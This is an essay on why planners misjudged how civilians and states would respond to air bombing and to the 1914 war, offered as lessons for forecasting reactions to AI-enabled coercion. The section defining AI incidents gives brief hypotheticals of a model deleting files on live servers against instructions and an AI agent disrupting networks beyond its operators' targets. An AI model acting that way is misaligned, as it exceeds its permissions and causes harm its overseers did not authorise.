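# Why planners misjudged how populations respond to new weapons, and what that implies for AI

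## The question and the terms it needs

In the 1920s and 1930s British officials prepared for a war that would open with a massive air attack on London. They expected the bombs to kill huge numbers of people, and many expected the survivors to break down. By December 1937 the government was discussing a request from London's police commissioner for some 17,000 regular troops to control the flight from the capital and prevent panic at stations. The next year a committee of eminent psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the British official history of wartime social policy, reconstructs these plans from the government's own papers. When the mass raids began in September 1940, there was no mass panic, although Titmuss adds in a later chapter, *Argument of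 Strain*, that people who did not panic may still have felt a great deal of anxiety.

The planners had very little experience of bombing to reason from, and governments have similarly little experience of artificial intelligence. They have to guess how people and rival states would react to cyberattacks by AI systems, convincing fake broadcasts, the prospect of one country gaining a lead in AI-driven weapons, and accidents that nobody intended as a threat. The older record may help with those guesses, but "planners overestimated panic" is too coarse a lesson to apply to AI, because such a forecast can fail at several points.

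### Four predictions in one

Predicting what a new weapon will do to a society involves four predictions. The first is the physical damage, including what the weapon will destroy and how many people it will kill or injure. The second is how individuals will then feel and behave, for instance whether they will flee, stay at home or go to work. The third is how those reactions will change politics, through votes, strikes, protest or a loss of faith in leaders. The fourth is how the government will respond, which may be to give in, hold out, hit back or change its policy.

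The political scientist Robert Pape uses a similar sequence to analyse air strategies. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he links force to targets, targets to a "mechanism", and the mechanism to political change. The mechanism is the planner's theory of why destroying these targets would alter the enemy's behaviour. One theorist expected a popular revolt, and another expected a shortage of weapons at the front. In *Making the Connection*, a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy, Ehrhard (1995) quotes an instructor there who valued the scheme because it makes students examine the assumed mechanism, when they would otherwise concentrate on choosing targets. The mechanism can be split further into individual reactions and political effects, since a person's fear and a country's politics leave different evidence. Pape also separates combat effectiveness, meaning how efficiently a force destroys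 its targets, from strategic effectiveness, meaning whether the destruction achieves the political goal. An air force can get better at destroying targets for years without learning anything about whether this achieves the goal.

Because the predictions form a chain, we should be much less confident in the whole than in any one part. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in ACOUP's *Collections*, makes this point about Giulio Douhet, the Italian officer whose *The Command of the Air* (1921) became the best-known case for winning wars by bombing cities. Douhet's theory required four things to be true: defenders could not find and intercept the bombers, the bombers could reach and hit their targets, they could carry enough explosive, and the bombing would then break civilian morale. If a forecaster gives each of four steps a 70 per cent chance of being right, provided the earlier steps are right,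 the chance that all four are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

The Allied bombing of German cities shows that a forecast can correctly predict people's mood but not their actions. Douhet, and Hugh Trenchard in Britain, expected attacks on cities to make people miserable enough to revolt. In *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported on interviews with 3,711 German civilians in June and July 1945 and concluded that bombing had left people defeatist, frightened and apathetic. But it also concluded that this mood did not lead to action that seriously endangered the German war effort until late 1944, largely because Nazi terror controlled the population. Germans who spoke to an occupying army had reason to play down their earlier loyalty, so the interviews alone would be weak evidence. The Survey also had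 other material, including morale reports that local intelligence agents had written for Nazi officials during the war.

### Who made the forecasts

Different people worked on different parts of the chain. Before 1914 the main military forecasters were the general staffs, the permanent planning bodies of armies. In interwar Britain the Air Staff, the equivalent body for the air force, estimated how many tons of bombs an enemy could drop and how many casualties each ton would cause. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated planning across the government, passed these figures to the civilian departments. Titmuss writes in *The Expected Attack* that the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute them and had to work out how many hospital beds they implied. From 1935 a new Air Raid Precautions Department in the Home Office used similar figures to plan civil defence, including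 rescue and first aid. Psychiatrists at London's teaching hospitals and clinics, acting on their own initiative, supplied the gloomiest estimates of mental breakdown.

The theorists Douhet, Trenchard, and, in the United States, Billy Mitchell made the boldest claims about the later steps, from frightened citizens to a government that sues for peace.

Officials seldom considered the question as a whole. Titmuss found that it came up in parts, as each scheme needed a number, such as how many ambulances or coffins to provide or how many people to move out of the cities. A department could do its sums competently and still carry over an error from the previous step.

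### Coercion by punishment and by denial

The attack that British planners feared was a form of coercion, the use of threats or limited harm to make a government or population change its behaviour. Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* appeared in 1966. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains that Schelling used "coercion" to cover both deterrence, a threat that keeps an adversary from starting something, and compellence, a threat that makes an adversary do something. Pape uses the word only for compellence. Writers often misunderstand each other because of this difference, so it helps to ask of any example whether the threat is meant to prevent a change or to force one.

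Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force, in which an army takes what it wants. An attacker using brute force needs to know how strong the victim is, but coercion leaves the final decision to the victim, so the attacker needs to know what the victim values, fears and is prepared to endure.

A target will comply only if it understands what the coercer wants and by when, and believes that the harm will come if it refuses and stop if it agrees. A government that expects to suffer either way has no reason to concede, so a coercer that has already done its worst has no leverage left. Compliance can also be humiliating because everyone can see it, whereas a state that is deterred can always say it never meant to attack.

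A coercer can influence a target's decision in two main ways. Punishment hurts civilians or the economy until the target gives in. Denial convinces the target that its military plan cannot succeed. Pape describes denial in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) as reducing the enemy's probability of success.

Suppose a government values a disputed province at 100, thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of keeping it by fighting on, and expects losses of 40 from the fighting. It fights, because the expected gain of 60 exceeds the expected losses. A coercer using punishment must push those losses above 60 to change the decision, while one using denial can leave them at 40 and reduce the chance of success. Once that chance drops below 40 per cent, the expected gain is smaller than the losses. Pape argues that losses a state could bear while it had a chance of winning become intolerable once it has none.

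The sum leaves out other things leaders weigh, such as their reputations and their own survival. A ruler who is safe in a bunker may also give little weight to the suffering of city-dwellers. This matters especially for punishment, which often harms one group of people in order to influence another.

The type of target does not always show which method a coercer is using. Bombers may hit a power station to leave families cold and dark, which is punishment, or to stop the arms factories it supplies, which is denial. Pape therefore sorts strategies mainly by mechanism. His scheme also includes "risk", which gradually raises the damage to civilians so that the target gives in to avoid further damage, and "decapitation", which aims at leaders and their communications. Biddle notes that most later writers have not adopted "risk" because it is hard to tell from punishment.

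### Morale, panic and rallying

Theorists of punishment expected it to work through civilian morale, a phrase that *Half the Battle* (Mackay, 2002) treats with some suspicion, quoting the historian Paul Addison, who called it "the woolliest concept of the war". The Home Intelligence Division of Britain's Ministry of Information, whose job was to measure morale, spent the first two years of the war tracking rumours, complaints and grumbles. But in October 1941 its director, Stephen Taylor, concluded that the final measure of morale was what people did, and how they did it, more than what they thought or said.

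Morale can mean mood (whether people are cheerful, frightened or resigned), conduct (such as going to work, volunteering or looting), or political support for the war. These can differ within one person. A machinist may lie awake in terror, go to work on time the next morning and think the government should make peace. Anyone who reports that morale "held" or "cracked" therefore conveys little without specifying which of these they measured. Among the four predictions, mood and conduct fall under individual reactions, and support for the war falls under politics.

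Panic here means flight or disorder in which people ignore one another and the practical options open to them. Fear alone is not panic, and neither is leaving a dangerous place in good order. Interwar officials tended not to separate these. During the German raids of 1917–18, as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in Underground stations on a single night, and the first committee on air raid precautions counted this among its reasons to fear for morale. Titmuss questions whether this was a sign of panic, at a time when the authorities had hardly begun to think about precautions or evacuation. A deep station was a sensible choice for someone in a flimsy house with no other shelter.

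The rally effect is a rise in support for a government when the country comes under attack. It concerns political support, so it can occur even when mood worsens and conduct is disrupted. Where it occurs, it works directly against punishment, in which the attacker hopes that suffering will turn people against their leaders. How often it occurs and how long it lasts are empirical questions.

### AI-enabled coercion and AI incidents

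AI-enabled coercion is coercion in which AI supplies or greatly strengthens the means, such as cyberattacks, drones, fake media or a threatened military lead. Like other coercion, it can work through punishment or denial. A state that uses AI to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks until the rival gives in is using punishment. A state that persuades its rival that AI-guided forces would defeat any invasion is using denial, and it may never need to harm a civilian. Evidence about populations under bombardment is therefore more relevant to punishment than to denial.

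An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or takes a serious unauthorised action, outside a purely simulated setting. For example, it is an incident if a model deletes files on a company's live servers against instructions, but not if it does so inside a sealed test copy. An incident need not involve a coercer, and without one there is no demand, no deadline and nobody to surrender to. A forecaster still has to predict the damage, the public's reaction, the political effect and the government's response, but that response is more likely to be a new law, an investigation or a halt to some activity than a concession to an enemy. Some events would fall under both headings, for example if a state used an AI agent to attack a rival's power grid and the agent also disrupted networks its operators had not meant to target.

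### What kinds of evidence there are

No one source covers all four predictions. The main kinds, and what each can show, are these:

- Government archives show what planners expected, whose figures they used and what they prepared for.
- Wartime records of hospital visits, absence from work and crime show conduct, and miss any distress that people kept to themselves.
- Interviews and wartime surveys show what people said they felt, which may depend on who was asking and when.
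- Statistical comparisons of many campaigns show which conditions tend to accompany a government's decision to concede.
- Natural experiments use chance differences in exposure, such as those caused by weather, to estimate what an attack itself changed.
- Polls from present wars show how stated opinion moves while attacks continue, at least among the people whom pollsters can reach.
- Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different information or scenarios, and so show what shifts stated opinion about an imagined event.
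- Incident reports, laws and official statements show what an AI system did and how governments reacted in public.

Medical records need particular caution because the British case relies on them heavily. In April 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, argued in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* that doctors were missing an epidemic of hidden illness. According to The Psychologist, he thought that shaken civilians were taking to their beds, too ashamed to see a doctor. A number of psychiatrists denied it. Croft (2016), in a thesis on wartime psychiatry, argues that officials and psychiatrists were making a political judgement as well as a medical one when they decided which reactions to the war were "normal", with health and pension policy in view. Jones, Woolven, Wessely and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World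 War*, re-examined the contemporary assessments and medical literature with the dispute over hidden illness in mind. They could say more about admissions for formal mental illness than about complaints such as unexplained indigestion, which a wartime doctor could easily have recorded as a stomach problem.

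## What governments and general staffs expected of war before 1914

Before 1914, Europe's governments and general staffs also had to forecast a kind of war that nobody had fought, between conscript armies of millions with fast-firing rifles and artillery. Many published forecasts reflected the short-war expectation, the belief that a coming war would be decided within weeks or months. Historians disagree about how many of the people who took Europe to war in 1914 believed it.

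### Reasons to expect a short war

Prussia defeated Austria in about seven weeks in 1866. Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who directed the campaign as chief of the Prussian general staff, was proud of its speed. In his 1881 *Memorandum of the Councils of War*, he contrasted it with the seven years Frederick the Great had spent fighting the same enemy. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies captured the French emperor within seven weeks of the declaration of war, although France fought on for almost five more months.

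Many officers credited Prussia's victory over France in the war of 1870 to its skill at moving men by rail, since the two sides had comparable forces. By 1914 the great powers had built their war plans around railway timetables. Longer wars made less impression. *The Most Terrifying Lesson of World War I*, an essay from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, lists the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War among the counterexamples that European soldiers played down or misread.

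Faith in attack also encouraged planners to expect a short war. The French general Henri Bonnal predicted in *La Guerre Prochaine* (1906) that the next war would be settled in less than a month. Political scientists later called this faith the "cult of the offensive" and traced it partly to the interests of armies as organisations.

There was also an economic argument for expecting a short war. On 23 July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that a war among four great powers would bring a complete collapse of European credit and industry. Grey thought the result in industrial countries would be worse than 1848, a year of revolutions across the continent. The German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, recalled in his *Reply to Sir Edward Grey* that Grey had repeatedly said war would be the greatest catastrophe the world had ever seen. Many bankers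 and industrialists concluded that a general war could last only three or four months. But a long war could also bring the ruin Grey predicted, so their conclusion depended on the further assumption that governments would stop fighting when ordinary finance and trade broke down.

### Moltke and Bloch foresee a long war

In May 1890 the elder Moltke told the German parliament that the next war, unlike those he had won, might last seven years or thirty. According to The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*, published that week, he reasoned that the great powers were now too heavily armed for one or two lost campaigns to make any of them accept hard terms. Even a badly beaten state might recover after a year or so and fight again. Moltke had a motive to make war sound terrible, because he was supporting a bill to enlarge the army and argued that only thorough preparation kept the peace.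 But his argument about recovery does not depend on that motive, and others in the army also doubted that a war could be decided quickly. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Prussian officer Colmar von der Goltz had argued in *The Nation in Arms* (1883) that no single battle would decide a war between mass armies.

The most detailed warning came from a civilian, Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune in railways. He published six volumes on future war in Russian in 1898. An English abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), opens with a long interview by the journalist W. T. Stead. The title misled people, and Farrugia (2013) notes in *Failure of Imagination?* that the English publishers forced it on Bloch. He claimed that war between great powers had become suicidal, but accepted that governments might start one anyway.

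Bloch's forecast began with the rifle, which could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and over a longer range. With smokeless powder, a soldier could also fire without a cloud of smoke giving away his position. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards of open ground. Attackers would therefore need to outnumber defenders by about eight to one. After an initial period of slaughter, he expected both armies to dig in and neither to be able to win a decisive victory.

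The contest would then move to the economy. Bloch reckoned that the five main continental powers would mobilise about ten million men and spend eight shillings a day on each man's upkeep. That came to about £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, more than he estimated all European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost. Mobilisation would also take men from the farms and trains from the food trade. Share prices would fall by 25 to 50 per cent, so governments would struggle to borrow and would have to print money, which would raise the price of everything the armies needed.

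Bloch said the toughness and patience of civilians would count "more than anything else" in a future war, and he doubted they had much of either. He thought modern Europeans were more nervous and excitable than their forefathers, and he asked how long people in Paris or Berlin would put up with a doubling of food prices. He expected the war to end in famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation".

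Soldiers gave Bloch's work a mixed reception. Farrugia reports that most German officers thought him a dilettante, and the military historian Hans Delbrück called the work amateurish. But Bloch got a hearing in 1901 at the Royal United Services Institution, a forum for officers in London.

### How Bloch's forecast turned out

Bloch's reputation rose sharply once the armies had dug in. *Science and the Great War*, written during the war, judged that his account of the fighting had largely come true and raised the question of whether famine, bankruptcy and social collapse would follow. In January 1916, Wells (1916) named Bloch in *What Is Coming* as the prophet who had come out of the war with the most honour. By the end of 1918, readers could compare the whole forecast with what had happened.

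| What Bloch expected | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Firepower would drive armies into trenches and stalemate | This happened in France and Belgium from late 1914; the eastern front moved much more | Largely right |
| The war would be long | It lasted just over four years | Right |
| Neither side could win by fighting | Allied armies beat the German army back in 1918 until its commanders wanted an armistice | Wrong in the end |
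| Ammunition would not run out | The main armies ran short of shells within months | Wrong |
| Most officers would die within weeks, leaving armies as helpless mobs | Officers died at very high rates, but armies replaced them and fought on | Half right |
| Credit would collapse | Markets seized up in August 1914; governments then borrowed and printed money for four years | Mostly wrong |
| Famine would decide the war | Hunger badly weakened Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia's cities; Britain and France escaped famine | Partly right |
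| Society would break up, with the gravest unrest perhaps in western Europe | Revolution came first in Russia, then in Germany and Austria-Hungary; Britain and France avoided it | Partly right |
| Russia could bear a great war best | The Russian monarchy was the first to fall | Wrong |

Bloch's predictions were most accurate for the battlefield, where he could measure ranges and rates of fire, and less accurate for societies. *Is War Now Impossible?* estimates how many days a year each country would go without bread if it had to live on its own grain. On figures for 1894–95, Britain would lack food for 274 days, Germany for 102, Italy for 75 and France for 36, while Russia had a large surplus. During the war, Britain kept its sea routes open and its people fed, while bread ran short in the Russian capital, the reverse of what a reader would have expected from these figures. Bloch had measured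 each country's dependence on imports, but he had much less evidence about whether its government could protect its shipping or run its railways. He knew that distribution mattered and warned that mobilisation would disorganise the railways, but he worried about this mainly for the industrial west.

The table simplifies Bloch's view of Russia. *Overcoming War* (Sapper 2008) credits him with predicting a Russian revolution. He was more cautious in the English edition of his own work, where he warned that Russians had few savings and that war might hurt them as badly as anyone, but still ranked Russia as the country best able to fight on.

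### Did leaders believe in a short war?

For much of the twentieth century, historians believed that people in 1914 had expected a short war. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, traces the idea from Bernadotte Schmitt, who wrote in 1958 that most people had expected a brief struggle, to Lancelot Farrar, whose research on Germany popularised the phrase "short-war illusion". By the 1980s it was the standard view. It offers a simple explanation of why leaders risked war in 1914, which is that they did not realise how terrible the risk was. CSBA still argued at the war's centenary that the failure to consider a long war had made war more likely.

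Stig Förster's *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995) treats the German general staff's supposed belief in a short war as a myth. It argues that many officers privately doubted a war would be short but planned for a short one anyway. According to Morgan-Owen, part of Förster's explanation is that German officers owed their high social standing to the claim that they could deliver victories, and admitting they could not would have put that standing at risk. Holger Herwig saw in this a "much darker side" to the German decision, since it implies that leaders knew they were gambling.

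It can be rational to plan for something you think unlikely. Suppose a general staff thinks a rapid offensive has a 30 per cent chance of winning the war quickly, and that its country has only a 10 per cent chance of winning a long war. It will prepare the offensive even though it expects it to fail. Germany was in roughly this position, because its opponents had more people and greater economic resources and would grow stronger as the war went on.

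One German decision is particularly good evidence of private doubt about a quick victory. The younger Moltke, the elder's nephew and chief of the general staff in 1914, chose not to march through the Netherlands. Morgan-Owen, citing Annika Mombauer, explains that Moltke wanted to keep the country neutral as a "wind pipe" through which Germany could import supplies if the war dragged on. The choice forced his armies into a narrower route through Belgium, which he would have had little reason to accept if he had been sure of winning in weeks.

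The French commander, Joseph Joffre, is a less obvious case because he launched costly offensives in August 1914. On Morgan-Owen's account, he did not expect them to win the war, but meant them to hold German troops in the west while Russia attacked in the east. He hoped the combined pressure would eventually bring Germany to negotiate. In Britain, Lord Kitchener began raising a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and met little political opposition. The Admiralty ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915.

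Morgan-Owen concludes that the leaders of no major power agreed that a war would be short, but the evidence for this is uneven. Most of the British measures date from after the war had begun, so they are weak evidence of what ministers had believed a year earlier. The shell shortages also show how little the armies had done to prepare industry for a long war, whatever their officers feared. It is therefore safer to say that states prepared mainly for a short war than that their leaders were confident of getting one.

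### Fears about their own people, and August 1914

Governments also worried whether their own people would fight. The historian Wolfgang Mommsen argued that Europe's traditional elites increasingly doubted their ability to govern in an age of mass politics. In 1914 they had some grounds for concern. Europe's socialist parties had debated since the 1890s whether to use a general strike to stop a war. In Russia, according to Morgan-Owen, 1.3 million workers took part in some 3,400 strikes between January and July 1914, and some observers expected a revolution. Austro-Hungarian officials feared a Serb uprising in Bosnia and southern Hungary. The British cabinet spent most of July on Ireland, where a private army of about 100,000 men opposed self-government.

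In France, the police kept a list, the Carnet B, of about 2,500 suspected agitators and spies to arrest on mobilisation. The army had allowed for up to 13 per cent of reservists failing to report.

In the last days of July about 750,000 members and supporters of the German Social Democratic Party joined protests against war, and British socialists rallied in Trafalgar Square on 2 August. In several Russian provinces men rioted when their call-up orders arrived. But there was no general strike. Once war came, many trade union leaders and socialist politicians backed national defence, partly because every government presented its own war as a response to aggression. The French interior minister decided not to order the arrests, and only about 1.5 per cent of French reservists failed to appear.

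Later writers often misjudged the public too, describing these weeks as a wave of enthusiasm. Many of the people who filled the squares had come for news. In Britain the rush to enlist came almost a month after the declaration of war, and in Germany too most men who volunteered did so after the war had begun. Morgan-Owen stresses the social pressure on men to do their duty, which they could feel while dreading the war. In the terms used for civilian morale, the mood was often frightened or sad, but conduct was orderly and political support for the war held firm. Governments that feared mass refusal had wrongly assumed that people who hated the idea of war would decline to take part in it.

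### How states kept going, and where they broke

The financial collapse Grey had predicted seemed to be starting before Britain entered the war. On 1 August the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 10 per cent, and people queued outside to exchange banknotes for gold. *A Popular History of The Great War* describes a country facing a possible run on all its banks, though it adds that "panic is not a fair word" for the scene.

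The government then issued its own paper currency, supported the financial markets, insured merchant ships against war risks and bought up sugar to prevent a shortage. Over the following years the warring states borrowed enormous sums, much of it from their own citizens through war bonds, and printed money to cover part of the rest. This postponed much of the cost and passed some of it on through inflation. Bloch had dismissed forced loans and paper money as a temporary expedient, but they lasted for years.

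Governments used rationing to deal with shortages that money could not solve. Germany began to ration bread early in 1915, and Britain introduced compulsory food rationing in 1918. Rationing can keep scarce food from going only to those who can afford it, provided the authorities can supply the promised amounts. Conscription replaced the dead and wounded, and let governments decide which skilled workers to keep in the factories. The continental powers already had it, and Britain adopted it in 1916.

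These measures worked only as well as the administration behind them. Russia grew plenty of grain, but its railways could not supply both the front and the cities. In March 1917 strikes and protests over bread spread through Petrograd, the capital. The unrest became a revolution when soldiers sent to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Germany lasted longer under a naval blockade that caused severe hunger from the winter of 1916–17. In January 1918 hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike, but the government suppressed the strikes and launched a great offensive in March. The army's commanders told the government to seek an armistice only at the end of September, after the offensive had failed and the Allies had broken through. Even then some Germans wanted to keep fighting, and Walther Rathenau, head of the electrical company AEG, called for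 a mass rising of the people. The naval mutiny and the revolution followed in November.

Farrugia ranks military factors first among the causes of Germany's defeat in 1918 and treats the collapse of support at home as a major additional cause. Germans had endured two years of hunger while their leaders still promised victory, and the political order fell once that promise was gone. This sequence fits Pape's account of coercion by denial, whereas defeat by hunger alone would have been a strong case for coercion by punishment. But hunger and war-weariness also wore down the army, so the military and domestic causes cannot be fully separated.

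Morgan-Owen adds that Britain and France learned to collect and debate realistic reports on how the war was going, while Germany's leaders kept looking for a way out by force, including unrestricted submarine warfare. Showalter (2014) writes in *On the Road to Modern War* that after the war, governments widely concluded that future success would require both effective government and a strong citizenry.

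### What the archives leave out

The archives show what officials planned much more clearly than what they believed. Joffre refused to explain his strategic intentions, partly to protect his own authority, so historians have to infer them from his orders and alliance commitments. On the German side, a British air raid on Potsdam in April 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's records.

The phrase "over by Christmas" is poor evidence that the British public sincerely expected a short war, though people often quote it as proof. Morgan-Owen finds that it emerged during the recruiting drive as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted. Italy, which entered the war in May 1915, is a rare case in which officials investigated public opinion beforehand. That February they found an "overwhelming lack of enthusiasm", at a time when it was becoming harder to oppose war in public without seeming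 a coward.

Governments sometimes avoided gathering the evidence. Bloch told Stead that a French minister, Auguste Burdeau, had appointed a committee of economists to find out how France would feed its people during a war. The military authorities objected as soon as the work began, and the government suspended the inquiry indefinitely.

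## Forecasts of air attack between the world wars

Bloch had to imagine his future war, but after 1918 forecasters of air war could reason from a few real raids. German airships and aeroplanes had killed 1,413 people in Britain, and Allied bombers had attacked towns in western Germany. Theorists used these raids to predict how whole nations would behave under bombing. The British Air Staff used them to estimate how many people each ton of bombs would kill or injure, and civil departments were still planning with that estimate in the late 1930s.

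### The theory of air attack on cities

In *The Command of the Air*, Douhet (1921) argued that an air force could not stop enemy bombers, so it should accept the damage they did and do more damage, faster. He asked readers to picture 20 tons of bombs falling within a few minutes on the centre of a large city. Explosives would wreck the buildings, incendiaries would set fire to them, and poison gas would keep rescuers away. The same could happen to 10, 20 or 50 cities in a day, and the news would reach towns that the bombers had not yet attacked. Public services and factories would stop, and people would flee to the countryside. They would then rise up and demand an end to the war before their army and navy had time to mobilise. Douhet thought such wars might be more humane than earlier ones because they would be short.

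He offered one example to support the claim about panic. At a funeral in Brescia for the victims of a small raid, a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy aeroplane and set off a panic. The story suggests that people are easily frightened soon after a raid, but it is not evidence that they would turn on their government.

Historians still dispute how much influence Douhet had, according to Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan's introduction to a 1983 reprint of Douhet, but British airmen had a similar doctrine of their own. In his despatch on the bombers he commanded in France during the last five months of the First World War, Hugh Trenchard put the "moral effect" of bombing at 20 times the material effect (Trenchard, 1919). He used this ratio to justify spreading his attacks over many German towns. His force was too small to destroy any one industrial centre, but if it kept changing targets, no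 town would feel safe.

The despatch gives no measurement to support the ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it. An investigator can count wrecked machines or lost working days, but has no common unit for comparing them with fear. Trenchard mentioned captured letters, which would show that some Germans were frightened. The Spectator (1919) remarked that most Londoners would agree with the ratio from their own experience. Trenchard went on to lead the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, when the Air Staff produced its first estimates for civil defence.

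Elsewhere in the despatch, however, Trenchard described a population that would adapt to bombing and keep working. He wanted to bomb by day as well as by night because, if the bombers came only at night, Germans could work by day and sleep at a distance.

Between the wars these ideas combined in the knock-out blow, the belief that a sudden air attack on a capital could end a war at its start. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a talk by the historian Brett Holman, traces the idea through newspapers, expert books and fiction, which often resembled one another closely. In the novel *Invasion from the Air* (1934), German bombers strike London before most people know that war has begun, and in a later attack 800 aircraft get past the defences.

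Until the late 1930s, planners had a good technical reason to doubt the air defences. London is roughly 50 miles from the coast, and observers could usually detect bombers only once they had crossed it. A First World War bomber covered that distance in around half an hour, but by the Second World War a bomber took about 10 minutes. Fighters needed much of the warning time just to climb. In 1939, radar could detect aircraft up to 120 miles away, which gave the defenders 30 to 40 minutes of warning.

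In *The bomber will always get through*, Baldwin (1932) told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, was then Lord President of the Council, a senior post in the cabinet. Radar was not yet available, and he argued that fighters defending one large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud. He concluded that the only defence was offence, which he said meant killing "more women and children more quickly than the enemy". He also asked whose morale the opening raids would shatter quickest, taking it for granted that somebody's would break.

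The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) counts Baldwin's speech among the most misunderstood famous speeches. He said in a debate on disarmament that the world ought to abolish its air forces if it could, but the speech's best-known line, taken alone, sounds like an argument for building bombers. The obstacle he saw to abolition was that any country with airliners would still have potential bombers.

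Both sides of British politics accepted his claim and used it to support opposite policies, so neither had any reason to question it. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin took the claim as proof that Britain needed as many military aircraft as its rivals, while Labour took it as proof that such an arms race was futile.

### How 300 tons of bombs became a forecast of 1.8 million casualties

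*The Expected Attack* shows how the official estimate was based on casualties per ton of bombs in the First World War. The Germans dropped about 300 tons on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, killed or injured, which is 16 per ton. The rate was much higher in crowded London, at 121 per ton for the two daylight raids and 52 for the sixteen night raids. In 1924 the Air Staff decided it was fair to assume 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

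The figure of 52 came from only 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. *The Expected Consequences* notes that the official history of the air war gave a higher tonnage, about 24.5, which lowers the rate to around 45. Two of the raids caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties. A disaster at a printing works in Long Acre, where people were sheltering in the basement, caused 123 of them. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or hurt in a rush for a shelter. Leaving out these last two groups and using the higher tonnage lowers the rate to about 38.

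The Air Staff changed its estimate of the weight of bombs much more than the casualty rate it used. London had received three tons of bombs in the worst raid of the First World War.

| Year of estimate | Expected weight of bombs | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
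| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first weeks | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

The 1937 figure looks oddly exact because the Air Staff reached it through a series of deductions. The staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to drop a total of 2,250 tons a day. It assumed a third would attack France, which left 1,500 tons. Allowances for British fighters and guns, counter-attacks, bad weather and forced landings brought this down to 644. The staff had therefore removed more than 70 per cent of the theoretical load, so it had not taken Baldwin's phrase literally. But it also warned that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, well above the daily capacity it had calculated for their whole bomber force.

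In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence needed a total for the whole attack, because it was considering compensation for death and injury. It assumed that the bombing would last 60 days. The sum can be reconstructed like this:

- 644 tons a day × 60 days = 38,640 tons
- 38,640 tons × 50 casualties per ton = 1,932,000 casualties
- a third of them killed = 644,000, leaving 1,288,000 injured

The committee itself estimated 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured. That total of 1.8 million is about 7 per cent lower, probably because the committee rounded the tonnage down, since 600 tons a day would give exactly 1.8 million.

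Later assumptions implied heavier casualties. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) applies the Home Office's 1938 casualty rate to the assumed 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day and 700 tons a day after that. This gives 168,000 people killed or seriously injured on the first day and more than two million in two months.

The Home Office had taken its new casualty rate from the Spanish Civil War. According to reports, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona in March 1938 had caused 3,000 casualties. From this the Air Raid Precautions Department derived a rate of 72 casualties per ton, with 24 killed, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured. The division between serious and slight injuries was arbitrary. About six months after adopting this rate, the Home Office received figures for practically the whole war in Barcelona, where 730 tons of bombs had caused only about 17 casualties per ton.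 Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed the later figures had seen them.

### What departments did with the numbers

Each department used the estimates in further calculations for its own planning. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office calculated that coffins would use 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month, at a cost of about £300,000. It considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime instead. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

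Officials estimated damage to property in the same way. The raids of 1914–18 had caused an average of £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs, but a government committee used the figure of £35,000 for the twelve months to May 1918. On that basis it warned of £550 million of damage in the first three weeks, about 5 per cent of the value of all insured property in the country. The Cabinet had already decided in 1937 that insurance against air raids was impossible.

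Planning for evacuation relied on the estimates too. In 1931 a sub-committee plotted where 100 tons of bombs could fall on London and concluded that they might close every main-line railway terminus and damage or destroy half the important power stations. It saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight", and suggested enlarging the police and putting a cordon round the city. The plans were more constructive by 1939, when the health departments had divided the country into areas to evacuate, areas to receive evacuees, and neutral areas in between.

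### Forecasts of flight and mental breakdown

Winston Churchill made the best-known forecast of a mass exodus. He told the Commons in November 1934 that continuous air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London, between a third and almost half of the nine million who lived in and around the capital. He worried mainly about how to feed, shelter and control them, a task he expected to absorb the army. But the government was itself planning to move people out, so the number who leave a bombed city is weak evidence of panic without evidence of how they leave.

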